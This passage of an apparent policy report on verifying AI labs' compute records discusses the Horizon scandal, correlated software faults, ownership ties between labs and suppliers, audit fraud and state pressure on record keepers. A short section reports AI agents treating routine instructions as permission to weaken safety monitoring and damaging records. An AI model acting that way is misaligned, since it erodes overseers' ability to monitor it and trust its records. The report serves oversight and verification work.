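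The larger problem for inspectors is that separation of duties protects a company from a dishonest employee much better than it protects outsiders from a dishonest company, because the engineers who request, approve and review a change all answer to the same executives. The rule does increase the number of people who have to know about an improper order. If each person has a 10 percent chance of refusing or reporting the order, and their choices are independent, an order that needs one person fails 10 percent of the time, and an order that needs five fails about 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Real colleagues' choices are less independent, and executives can choose loyal people.

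### The Post Office Horizon case

Britain's Post Office relied for years on records that appeared to confirm one another, which led to one of the country's worst miscarriages of justice. Subpostmasters ran most of its branches under contract. From 2000 the branches kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system operated by the technology company Fujitsu. An online version replaced the original in 2010. At the end of each trading period of four or five weeks, a subpostmaster counted the cash and stock and entered the totals, which Horizon compared with its own figures. The subpostmaster had to make up any shortfall.

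Many shortfalls had no apparent cause. The Post Office blamed carelessness or dishonesty and brought prosecutions. One subpostmaster, Seema Misra, told a jury in 2010 that Horizon was to blame for about £74,000 missing from her branch in Surrey. A Fujitsu engineer gave expert evidence for the Post Office, and the court sentenced Misra, who was pregnant, to 15 months in prison. The Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026) reported in June that hundreds of subpostmasters had been wrongfully convicted and that compensation claims were still open.

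In 2019 the High Court ruled on the reliability of the Post Office's Horizon system, in a case brought by Alan Bates and other subpostmasters. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) found that the original system was "not remotely robust" and that bugs in both versions had caused errors in branch accounts. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs with a lasting effect on the accounts.

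Fraser also found that Fujitsu could remotely insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. The Post Office and Fujitsu had publicly admitted to much less. The fuller account emerged mainly because of Richard Roll, who had worked in Fujitsu's support centre from 2001 to 2004 and had since become a podiatrist. He testified that he and his colleagues had often logged in to branch systems remotely. A senior Fujitsu witness at first called Roll's testimony misleading and later corrected his own statement. Fujitsu's chief architect for Horizon confirmed that a transaction inserted remotely would look as if the subpostmaster had made it.

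The controls on this power were poor. For many years everyone in the support centre, about 30 people in Roll's time, had a role called APPSUP, although internal documents recorded that they should not have had it. The experts for both sides agreed that its holders could do almost anything. Fujitsu kept no logs of privileged users before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs recorded only when they logged on and off. As far as the records show, staff used the role about once every working day. Fujitsu had a written procedure for changes to live data, but it issued many of the forms after the changes had been made. Often the person who requested a change was also supposed to monitor it, which separation of duties is meant to prevent.

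Most of the trouble Fraser described came from software faults and from investigators who assumed that the user was at fault, and he did not have to find a conspiracy. The support staff said their purpose was to repair problems, but nobody could show afterwards which changes they had made, so the records could not settle a dispute.

The Post Office seemed to have several sources: the accounts on the branch terminal, the data in its own management systems, one of which was called Credence, and Fujitsu's detailed audit archive, which included users' keystrokes. But the branch accounts and the Post Office's data had a common origin, because Horizon collected the transactions from the branches and passed them on to the Post Office's systems. If both showed the same shortfall, a second organisation would appear to have confirmed it, even though the data came from the same system.

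The Post Office's copy also had its own weaknesses. A 2011 review by the accountants EY found that several users of Credence, including some with generic logins, could change its reports without any documented request or approval. The following year, Credence data indicated that the subpostmaster at Lepton, in Yorkshire, had reversed a £76.09 telephone bill payment. He denied it and hired a forensic accountant, and the audit archive showed that he was right.

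Fraser considered the archive far better evidence than the management data and saw no good reason not to consult it in a dispute. But the Post Office could get it only by asking Fujitsu, which charged for requests above an annual allowance, and the Post Office usually relied on its own data. The archive was not fully separate either, because Fujitsu kept it. It was also designed to store whatever reached it from the counter, so even a perfectly kept archive could have contained an inserted transaction that looked like the subpostmaster's.

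Records held outside Horizon could help expose its errors. On 9 May 2016, during a national outage, Angela Burke paid £150 to a customer at a branch in Brough, and Horizon lost the withdrawal. She found the customer, who still had his receipt, and went with him to his bank, the TSB in Goole. His bank statement showed that the money had left his account, and the Post Office then corrected her accounts. The bank's record was not fully independent, because the bank had learned of the withdrawal through Horizon. But the bank kept its own ledger, and the customer could complain if it debited him wrongly. The receipt also came from Horizon, but Fujitsu's engineers could not edit the customer's copy.

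The Post Office also compared its transactions with the records of its clients, such as banks and the lottery operator, and by the time of the trial most of these comparisons were automatic. It issued more than 100,000 corrections in many of the years in dispute. The comparisons were a real check, but they covered only transactions that involved a client, so nobody outside had a record of a book of stamps bought with cash. The experts also agreed that errors in clients' data had caused errors in branch accounts.

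Computer Weekly reported that, before giving his judgment, Fraser said he had "grave concerns" about the evidence of Fujitsu employees and would send a file to the director of public prosecutions. A public inquiry led by the retired judge Wyn Williams later published the first volume of its report, on the human cost and compensation, in July 2025.

In its public denials, the Post Office had repeated what Fujitsu told it, and may not have known the full extent of the access. The most useful lesson for an inspector is that when another company runs the system, a record keeper can sincerely say that nobody else can change its records and be wrong.

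### AI agents as administrators

In a lab that automates its research, some administrators will be software agents. Agents that launch experiments need access to the scheduler, and they may also restart failed servers, clean up storage and update dashboards. A lab may give all of them one service account because that is simpler than managing hundreds. That account would then link records that used to have different human administrators.

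Agents can damage records without anyone intending to deceive. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. If a lab's agents could damage its job records in the same way, the lab might unknowingly give inspectors a false account.

Agents also weaken separation of duties. If one agent proposes a change and another approves it, the log shows two steps, but both agents may run on the same model, follow instructions from the same engineer and make the same mistakes. Agents also reduce the number of accomplices a lab needs for a deception. An executive who needed five engineers to cooperate would face five chances of refusal, but someone who controls the agents' instructions may face only one. An agent might refuse too, but if its copies tend to decide alike, adding more of them hardly raises the chance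 that one will refuse.

Responsibility is also harder to trace if agents act through an engineer's login, because the log will show that engineer's name, much as Horizon could show a subpostmaster's name on a transaction that Fujitsu had inserted. Labs could reduce the problem by giving each agent its own identity and keeping agents out of the systems that store logs and backups. A human outside the research chain would then have to approve any change to an old record.

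### Programs that fail together

Two record keepers can also share a software fault, like the two utilities that bought the same faulty meter. The natural remedy is to use different software written by different people, and a famous experiment tested how well this works.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers rely on this assumption when they run several such programs side by side and trust the majority. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. The researchers ran the 27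 accepted programs on one million random cases and compared them with a reference version that had already passed several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9 percent of the cases. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, but independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have done so on only about 126. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

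The programmers had not copied one another. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the task's limited precision. Others forgot, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, that the line could run in both directions from the middle point. About half the faults occurred in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

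The researchers were cautious about generalizing because they had tested one small problem, mostly with students who had little industry experience. However, the program written by their most experienced real-time programmer also shared faults with others. They concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

The result has held up with AI programmers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies, which wrote programs in three languages. The 48 programs that passed the entry test failed together on 429 of a million cases, when independence predicted about 115. Combining the programs still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three that voted failed 131 times. More than two thirds of the possible groups of three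 never failed. Many of the shared faults came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which extends such tests to twelve language models and 224 problems, points out that earlier experiments relied on separate human teams. With language models, the only separation comes from the choice of model, programming language and prompt.

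Inspectors can therefore expect software from different vendors to reduce shared errors but not remove them. In compute accounting, the difficult cases might include jobs that run past midnight at the end of a month, machines that restart mid-job, and clocks that disagree. Horizon had a small clock problem, in which timestamps in Credence and in Fujitsu's data differed by an hour. If two billing programs both lose jobs that restart, their totals will agree but both will be too low.

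### A vendor's fault and a vendor's access

A shared fault and a vendor's power to alter records are different risks, although the same contract may create both. A fault affects records regardless of anyone's interests, and inspectors may be able to find it by running a known job and checking the result. A test job will not reveal latent control, meaning access that nobody has used. What a vendor can do depends on its position.

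| Vendor's position | Can it introduce a shared fault? | Can it change stored records? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes software that the record keeper installs and runs | Yes | Not directly |
| Sends updates that install automatically | Yes | Indirectly, through an update |
| Has a login for remote support | Yes | Yes, within the limits of that login |
| Hosts the records on its own systems | Yes | Yes |

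SchedMD, which develops Slurm, normally has no access to a lab's scheduler records, because a lab can install Slurm from its published code without giving SchedMD a login. Nvidia, which makes most AI accelerators, announced in December 2025 that it had acquired SchedMD. In the invented case, one vendor could therefore have supplied both the software behind the scheduler records and the chips behind the support data. This would make a shared fault more likely, but it would not by itself let Nvidia alter the lab's job log.

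Fujitsu wrote much of Horizon, ran it, repaired it and kept the archive, so it was responsible for the faults and could also change the accounts. The Post Office depended on Fujitsu to tell it whether a shortfall came from a bug, and Fujitsu had a commercial interest in the answer. A document from a 2017 Post Office executive meeting described the contract as a "cash cow" for the company.

Different record keepers can also share a vendor of this kind. Suppose the electricity utility and the cloud provider rent billing software from the same company, which hosts their data. Neither can access the other's records, and the lab cannot access either set, but some of the vendor's engineers can access both. Replacing one of the two systems would remove the link, but few utilities would change their billing system for an inspector. It would be cheaper for the utility to send inspectors its raw meter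 readings before they enter the vendor's software.

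## Companies that hold the records but answer to the same owner

A vendor with logins at two companies can change both sets of records, and an owner of both companies can do the same without a login by telling each company's managers what to report. If one group owns a lab and the cloud provider that bills it, the invoice is hardly more independent than the lab's own log, even if different teams keep the two records on different machines. Before inspectors treat an invoice as a separate source, they need to know who can give orders to the company that issued it.

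Lawyers and accountants have long had tests for whether separate companies answer to the same owner. They designed these tests for other purposes, such as stopping a group from hiding debts in a subsidiary or finding the person behind a shell company, so inspectors cannot use them unchanged.

### Votes and the power to appoint managers

The simplest test of control is a majority of the votes. A shareholder with more than half can normally choose the board, which chooses the managers who direct the staff keeping the records. But an investor can also control a company with fewer votes. IFRS 10, the international accounting standard on when one company must include another in its accounts, covers these cases in detail. The EU adopted it through *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1254/2012* (2012).

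Under IFRS 10, an investor controls a company if it has power over the activities that most affect the company's returns, shares in those returns, and can use its power to change them. The standard sets no fixed percentage of votes below one half that gives control, and in its worked examples the result depends on who holds the other votes.

| Largest investor's votes | Other votes | Does the investor have power? |
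|---|---|---|
| 48% | Thousands of holders, none above 1% | Yes |
| 45% | Two holders with 26% each, three with 1% each | No |
| 45% | Eleven holders with 5% each | Unclear without more facts |
| 40%, plus a contractual right to appoint, dismiss and pay the managers | Twelve holders with 5% each | Yes |
| 35% | Three holders with 5% each, the rest scattered; holders usually cast 75% of all votes | No |

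The investor with 35 percent holds about 47 percent of the votes usually cast, so the other shareholders can still outvote it. Accountants treat the investor with 40 percent as having control because it can appoint the managers, even if it has never done so and is unlikely to.

They also count some rights that an investor does not yet hold. In one example, an investor has contracted to buy a majority of the shares in 25 days, and the shareholders cannot meet for 30 days. The investor already has power, because nobody else can change the company's policies before the purchase. In another, an investor holds a third of the votes and some debt that it could convert into shares, which would raise its votes to 60 percent. This investor also has power, because the conversion price is not far above the value of the shares and closer ties with the company would benefit it.

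Inspectors need a wider test of control than IFRS 10 provides. Record-keeping is seldom among the activities that most affect a company's returns, so a contractor could have complete power over a company's invoices without controlling the company under that standard. Fujitsu had that kind of power over the Post Office's branch accounts. The standard also excludes any party that takes no share of the returns, such as a government ministry, even if the company has to obey it.

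### Vetoes

Some shareholders can block decisions but cannot impose them, which competition lawyers call negative control. It arises, for example, when two companies each own half of a joint venture. Under the Australian version of the accounting standard, AASB (2011), a right to block ordinary business decisions can prevent another investor from having control. A lender's right to stop a borrower from taking large new risks, which accountants call a protective right, is too narrow to have that effect.

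A shareholder with only a veto cannot order a cloud provider to issue a false invoice, but it might stop the provider from giving inspectors its raw metering data or from moving its billing off a system the shareholder runs. Inspectors should therefore ask about vetoes when a provider is slow to cooperate, though a veto is a weak reason to doubt the records they already have.

### Owners behind owners

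A company's *beneficial owner* is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, even through other companies. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, tightened its rules on beneficial ownership in 2022 and published *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) to help countries apply them. FATF gives a 25 percent stake as an example of a threshold for beneficial ownership, but Open Ownership's *FATF recommendation 24*, a briefing from a group that campaigns for ownership transparency, warns that readers tend to mistake such examples for formal recommendations.

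The EU's current directive also treats a stake of more than 25 percent as a sign of ownership, and a regulation that applies from July 2027 will include stakes of exactly 25 percent. Both cover control by other means, such as a right to appoint most of the board. The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 combined a 25 percent test with a test of "substantial control". In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report. Inspectors who want to know who owns a private American cloud provider may have to ask the provider.

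A percentage alone can mislead when ownership runs through a chain. Suppose a woman owns 51 percent of a holding company, which owns 51 percent of a second company, which owns 51 percent of an electricity utility. Her share of the utility's profits is 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13 percent, well below the threshold. But her majority at every level lets her choose the utility's managers. If she also controls the lab, the meter readings and the lab's log belong to one linked set. The EU rules would catch her through their test of control, but someone who only multiplied the percentages would miss her.

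### A customer the company cannot afford to lose

The rules work least well when an investor is also an important customer. For example, a lab might own 20 percent of a small cloud provider and rent 60 percent of its capacity, while dozens of investment funds own the other shares.

| Test | Threshold | Does the lab control the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes | More than 50% | No |
| IFRS 10 | Practical ability to direct the company | Probably not, unless the lab can choose the managers |
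| International rule on "significant influence" (IAS 28) | Presumed at 20% of votes | No, but accountants presume that it has influence |
| FATF and EU ownership rules | About 25%, or control by other means | Probably not |
| US reporting law | 25% or substantial control | An American provider has nothing to report |

Economic dependence can be evidence of control under IFRS 10, but it is not enough by itself. In the AASB text, an investor may have more than a passive interest if the company relies on it for funding or critical supplies, or does much of its business on the investor's behalf. Accountants give more weight to signs that the investor can in practice appoint managers or direct major transactions.

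Under these rules the provider is separate from the lab, yet the lab could ruin it by leaving. The provider's managers might alter an invoice to keep the contract. They could also refuse, because a false invoice could put them in prison, which is worse than losing a customer. Inspectors should place the provider in the lab's linked set if the lab chose the person who runs the provider's billing. Otherwise they should count it as a separate source under pressure, and assume it is more likely to let a lie through.

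### Labs in the same group as their cloud provider

Several frontier developers share an owner with businesses or facilities that could hold records of their computing. Google DeepMind and Google Cloud both belong to Alphabet, and Google designs many of the AI chips it uses. Alibaba develops the Qwen models and runs a large cloud business. Meta builds data centres for its own use, so much of its work may produce no cloud invoice. SpaceX develops its own language models and owns large AI supercomputers.

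The invented case had five record sources in four organisations. The number of separate owners falls as one group takes on more roles. The likelihood ratios below assume that a lie gets past each separate owner one time in ten and that no further links exist.

| Arrangement | Separate owners of the five sources | Likelihood ratio if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| The lab rents another company's chips from an unrelated cloud provider | Lab, cloud provider, utility, chip maker | 10,000 |
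| The lab rents chips that the cloud provider designed itself | Lab, cloud provider, utility | 1,000 |
| One group owns the lab, the cloud and the chip designs | Group, utility | 100 |

In the last arrangement, the electricity meter is the only source outside the group, and if the group generates its own power on site, there is no outside source.

Whether a company's records count as outside evidence can depend on which lab is being inspected. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029 for access to SpaceX's supercomputers. SpaceX's usage records would be internal evidence about its own models and outside evidence about Anthropic's. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, so it has less reason than most suppliers to hide a violation by Anthropic, although it would not want to lose the payments.

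### Suppliers that own part of their customers

Anthropic and OpenAI do not belong to a cloud group, but their suppliers own large parts of both.

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. All of those shares are non-voting, so neither Amazon nor Google can outvote the founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company formed by the seven co-founders owns a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

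Amazon also holds notes, a form of debt, that would raise its stake to 23.6 percent if it converted them all. It can convert them only while its stake is no higher than 12 percent, but Lichtenberg reports that Amazon chose not to waive this cap for the share sale, which implies that it could have. If Amazon can waive the cap, it is a weak limit on Amazon's power. A stronger limit is that the shares Amazon has received carry no votes. If the shares from future conversions also carry none, converting the notes would add to Amazon's profits without giving it the power that the investor with convertible debt had in the accounting example.

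Google and Amazon also rent computing capacity to Anthropic. Lichtenberg found that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". As long as Anthropic's use stays under these minimums, its total payments are weak evidence of how many machines it ran.

Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the chip manufacturer TSMC also have stakes in Anthropic. They joined Google and Microsoft in buying $26 billion of its non-voting stock alongside the public sale. Google and Nvidia committed $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the sale price, $10 billion buys less than 1 percent of the company.

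Broadcom has a closer financial tie. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes a contract under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of quarterly rent on equipment. No cash changes hands, and the interest is added to the debt. Auditors often check an invoice against the bank payment that settles it, but here they would have no payment to check, only the two companies' books. Rijo also reports that some suppliers' investments depend on how many chips arrive and how much revenue Anthropic earns. Those terms give both sides a reason to count chips accurately, although the public versions of the contracts omit the capacity figures.

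At OpenAI, the size of a stake is an even poorer guide to power. According to Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026), Microsoft held 27 percent and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation 26 percent, but only the foundation appoints the board. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) also describes the foundation as in control of the commercial business. In February, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). Amazon pledged $50 billion, and Nvidia and the investment group SoftBank pledged $30 billion each. Amazon and Nvidia both supply OpenAI, so suppliers pledged nearly three quarters of the new money. If Microsoft bought none of the new shares, its stake would have shrunk to about 23.5 percent, below the 25 percent line, without any change in what it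 could order OpenAI to do.

Amazon ended up with roughly 5 percent of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. A supplier can also depend on its customer. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total.

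Inspectors could not learn all this from one company's filings. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and counted 18 ties. The prospectus listed 12 of them, including four that the partners also listed. The partners listed four others, and neither side listed the remaining two. The prospectus's section on related parties covers holders of voting shares, so it does not cover the suppliers with the largest non-voting stakes.

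### Interest in the lab's success, and power over its records

At the sale price, Amazon's Anthropic shares were worth about $161 billion. If inspectors caught the lab in a serious violation, Amazon could lose much of that value and a large customer, so it has a motive to help hide one. But Amazon cannot use its shares to order Anthropic to alter a scheduler log, and Anthropic cannot order Amazon to alter an invoice. Amazon would have to decide to falsify its own records, which could lead to prosecution and mislead its auditors and shareholders.

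Common control can weaken the evidence far more than a financial interest does. Five separate sources that each let a lie through one time in ten give a likelihood ratio of 100,000. If a financial interest raises that chance to three in ten for the cloud provider and the chip maker, the ratio falls to 1 / (0.1³ × 0.3²), or about 11,000. A 5 percent chance that one party controls all five sources cuts the ratio to about 20. The 11,000 figure is too high if the same scandal would hurt both suppliers, because if one helped conceal the lie, the other would be more likely to help too.

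Companies with close ties can still keep separate books. Cape Fear Advisors found that on 30 September 2026, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. The gap suggests that neither company copied the other's figure, but it isn't evidence of what they would do if they had something to hide.

### Why auditors prefer outside evidence

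*Statement of Auditing Standards 500* (2004), from the Hong Kong accountants' institute (HKICPA), advises that evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from independent sources outside the company and when the auditor obtains it directly. A company's managers can alter its ledger but usually not its bank's. Auditors also gain more assurance from different sources that agree than from any one of them alone.

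The institute called these generalisations "subject to important exceptions". An independent outsider may be unreliable if it does not know the facts, like a cloud provider that bills from usage figures the lab supplied. The rule also applies only to independent sources, and a company in the same group is not one. Auditors are not trained to authenticate documents, so a good forgery may get past them. The institute added that more evidence may not make up for poor evidence.

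### The Longtop confirmations

In 2011 the rule failed at Longtop Financial Technologies, a Chinese financial software company listed in the United States. The accounting firm Deloitte had approved its accounts for six years in a row, and each audit included confirmations, in which a bank states how much money a client has on deposit. The columnist Floyd Norris, in an excerpt on China Digital Times, noted that Deloitte got them directly from the banks, whereas the auditors of Satyam, an Indian technology company with a huge fraud of its own, had relied on the company to supply them.

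Deloitte described the rest in its resignation letter, which Going Concern's *Based on This Letter, You May Get the Impression That Deloitte Staff* reproduces in full. During the audit for the year to March 2011, Deloitte made follow-up visits to certain banks. Bank staff said they had no record of some transactions and that earlier confirmation replies were false. Deposits differed significantly from the confirmed amounts, and the banks reported large loans that were missing from Longtop's books.

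Deloitte began a second round of confirmations on 17 May. Within hours, Longtop officials, including the chief operating officer, stopped it. The company called banks and claimed that Deloitte was not its auditor, and its staff seized confirmation papers on bank premises. They threatened to keep Deloitte's staff in Longtop's offices unless the audit files stayed there, and then took some of the files. On 20 May the chairman told a Deloitte partner that there had been "fake revenue in the past" and therefore fake cash on the books. When asked who was involved, he answered "senior management".

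Deloitte resigned on 22 May, and Longtop made the resignation letter public the next day, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator. The SEC later went to court to obtain Deloitte's audit papers, but the firm argued that Chinese law forbade it to hand them over.

### Collusion without control

Longtop did not own the banks, and nothing in Deloitte's letter suggests that Longtop could give them orders. Deloitte did not explain how the earlier replies came to be false. Bank employees may have signed them knowingly, or someone may have intercepted the requests and forged the answers. Norris favoured the first explanation in RealClearMarkets' *Chinese Frauds Fooled Even Big Investors* (2011), writing that Deloitte had apparently gone to the banks' headquarters this time instead of the local branches that had replied before.

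If he was right, this was *collusion*, an agreement to deceive between parties that do not control each other. A colluder has to find a willing partner, and each person it approaches may refuse, report the offer or later confess. A controller can give an order to someone whose job depends on obeying. But control usually leaves signs, such as share registers, contracts and passwords, before anyone uses it, whereas two companies that will collude next year may have no unusual tie today. Inspectors can therefore search for control in advance, but they mostly have to counter collusion by making it harder to arrange and easier to expose.

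The Longtop case is strong evidence against treating a separately owned company as a safe source. The auditor wrote directly to outside banks and still received false answers. But separate ownership is also why the fraud came out. Longtop, or its accomplices, falsified letters about the banks' records, but the records themselves were apparently accurate because Longtop could not change them. If one owner had controlled both Longtop and the banks, a visit to the banks might have turned up ledgers that matched the letters.

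An inspector should therefore ask a cloud provider for its metering data rather than a letter from its account manager for the lab. Going to headquarters, as Deloitte apparently did, may help less than it did at Longtop. A bank's head office had little to gain from protecting one branch's customer, but when a cloud provider holds a $161 billion stake in the lab, the people with the most to lose from an honest answer may be at headquarters. The engineers who run the meters may be better witnesses.

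## Pressure from the host state on otherwise separate record keepers

The engineers who run a cloud provider's meters may own no shares in the lab, but they usually live in a country whose government can summon them, search their offices and forbid them to talk about it. In the invented case, the lab, the cloud provider and the utility are all in the host state. That government may have signed the agreement and still want the forbidden project to continue, perhaps because it suspects a rival of cheating. It would therefore have a reason to help the lab hide the project.

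### The argument against domestic cross-checks

A critic could argue that comparing records within one country is useless against such a government:

1. The host state can compel or persuade every record keeper on its territory to cooperate.
2. It can keep its orders secret.
3. It can coordinate the false records so that they match.
4. Agreement among those records therefore shows nothing about a violation that the state wants hidden.

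The conclusion follows if the government really has these powers. History is a better guide than statutes to what governments have managed to do, since statutes show only what a government may order.

### What the law can order

A duty to *disclose* requires a company to give the state a copy of its records. A duty to *assist* requires it to do something for the state, such as installing equipment or writing software. A duty to *falsify* would require it to alter its records or lie about them. Only falsification directly makes a record wrong, but disclosure can help a forger, because a ministry that has read the utility's readings and the provider's invoices knows which figures its false documents have to match.

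The CLOUD Act of 2018, the American law that Europeans mention most often, requires providers of communication and remote computing services to preserve, back up or disclose customer data that they control, whether they store it in the United States or abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government direct providers to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad. That help must serve the collection of intelligence, so the section gives no basis for ordering a false invoice.

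Companies listed on US stock exchanges must keep accurate books, but section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act lifts that duty for anyone acting on a written national-security directive from the head of a federal agency, issued under the president's authority. A directive expires after a year unless the agency renews it, and the agency must send the intelligence committees of Congress a yearly summary. The clause does not oblige anyone to falsify records, but a cloud provider that left a secret project out of its books on such a directive would escape one of the charges that normally deter false accounting.

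China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. This covers electricity utilities as well as cloud providers. The article does not mention false records, but it also does not list the kinds of help the state may ask for. In 2018 Huawei's lawyers argued that Chinese law did not allow the authorities to order the company to plant backdoors in its equipment. Clarke (2019) replied in *The Zhong Lun Declaration on the Obligations of Huawei and Other Chinese Companies under Chinese Law* that what the government can do in practice matters more than the wording of its statutes.

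Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, a minister can, with a judge's approval, give a telecommunications operator a national security notice. The notice requires the operator to take whatever steps the minister considers necessary, including providing services that help an intelligence agency work more securely. The Act defines operators broadly enough to include cloud providers.

| Law | Disclose data? | Assist the state? | Falsify records? | Keep the order secret? |
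|---|---|---|---|---|
| US CLOUD Act | Yes | No | No | If a judge orders it |
| US FISA, section 702 | Yes | Yes, with collecting intelligence | No | Yes |
| China's National Intelligence Law | Yes, as a form of assistance | Yes, with intelligence work | Not mentioned | Yes |
| UK Investigatory Powers Act | Yes | Yes, in broad terms | Not mentioned | Yes, unless a minister agrees otherwise |

None of these laws expressly requires anyone to falsify records. The American and British powers in the table are aimed at communications and computing companies, so they would not normally cover an electricity utility's meter readings. As written, China's laws best fit the claim that the state can compel every record keeper.

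### Persuasion and state ownership

Governments also get help without a legal order. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several American telephone companies gave the National Security Agency access to calls or records without the court orders that the law normally required. Qwest refused, according to its former chief executive. The press did not expose the surveillance until December 2005, and in 2008 Congress protected the companies from lawsuits. Nobody showed that the companies had falsified their own records, but the episode is strong evidence that a state with independent courts can get secret cooperation by asking for it.

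States own some record keepers outright. The French state owns the power company EDF, whose subsidiary Enedis reads most of the country's electricity meters. The US federal government owns the Tennessee Valley Authority, which generates power for the Memphis area, where SpaceX runs AI supercomputers. China's largest grid company is also state-owned. In 2025, the UAE's national security adviser also chaired G42, the company developing Abu Dhabi's largest AI data-centre project.

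Inspectors can ask every host whether the law covers the keeper of a particular record, whether an independent judge must approve an order, whether the record keeper can challenge it publicly, and whether the state owns the record keeper or provides much of its income. The answers differ between countries and between records in the same country.

American companies sometimes resist their government publicly, while similar resistance by Chinese companies is hard to find. In 2016 Apple openly refused a court order to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. But disputes over intelligence can stay hidden in either country. Yahoo secretly fought an American surveillance directive in 2007 and 2008, lost, and complied after the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The court papers became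 public only in 2014.

### Orders that nobody may mention

The claim about secrecy has the best legal support. An American judge can bar a provider from telling anyone about a warrant or subpoena if disclosure would endanger someone or seriously harm an investigation. The FBI can attach a similar ban to a national security letter, its own written demand for customer records, and the recipient can ask a court to review the ban. In China, leaking secrets of intelligence work can lead to detention or prosecution. In Britain, a company needs a minister's permission to reveal that it has received a notice.

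An inspector therefore cannot rely on asking a record keeper whether it has received an order. Some companies have tried to get around gag orders with a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they have received no secret demands, which they stop publishing when one arrives. Courts have not settled whether a government could force a company to keep publishing a canary that had become false, which would be a duty to falsify.

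Orders that are secret by law sometimes leak. In early 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple a few weeks earlier to provide access to its customers' encrypted backups. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers later that month. An order is more likely to leak if the company objects to it, and a provider that profits from the lab may not object.

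### Microsoft France before the Senate

A French Senate hearing on 10 June 2025 illustrated how these powers affect a company. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, senators asked Anton Carniaux, general counsel of Microsoft France, to promise that data from UGAP, the state body that buys services for schools and town halls, would never reach the US government without France's agreement. Carniaux answered that he could not guarantee this under oath.

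He added that the situation had never occurred. Microsoft checks each American request and can refuse one that is formally unfounded, but it must comply with a valid one. The company wants to inform affected customers but must first ask the American authorities for permission.

The testimony is good evidence that a foreign parent company's government can reach data held through a French subsidiary, and that customers might not find out. It is no evidence that Microsoft ever handed over French data. It also does not show that Washington could make Microsoft alter a record, because the senators were asking about confidentiality, and giving a government a copy of billing records does not make the originals less accurate.

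The statement that it had never happened is also weak evidence about latent control, meaning power that nobody has yet used. The senators asked only about the United States. If they had asked whether Microsoft France could refuse a valid order from a French court, the answer would also have been no, as it would be for any company asked about the state in which it operates.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

To hide a violation, a state also has to make its false records agree with one another. One of the best-documented attempts followed an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, in April and May 1979, after spores escaped from a military microbiology facility. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of germ weapons, so it had a treaty violation to hide.

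The authorities controlled nearly every obvious source. The KGB, the Soviet security service, took hospital and autopsy records. Health officials blamed meat from infected animals, and foreigners could not visit the city to check. In 1988 senior Soviet physicians presented the same explanation in the United States, reporting 96 cases, of which 79 were intestinal and 17 affected the skin, and 64 deaths.

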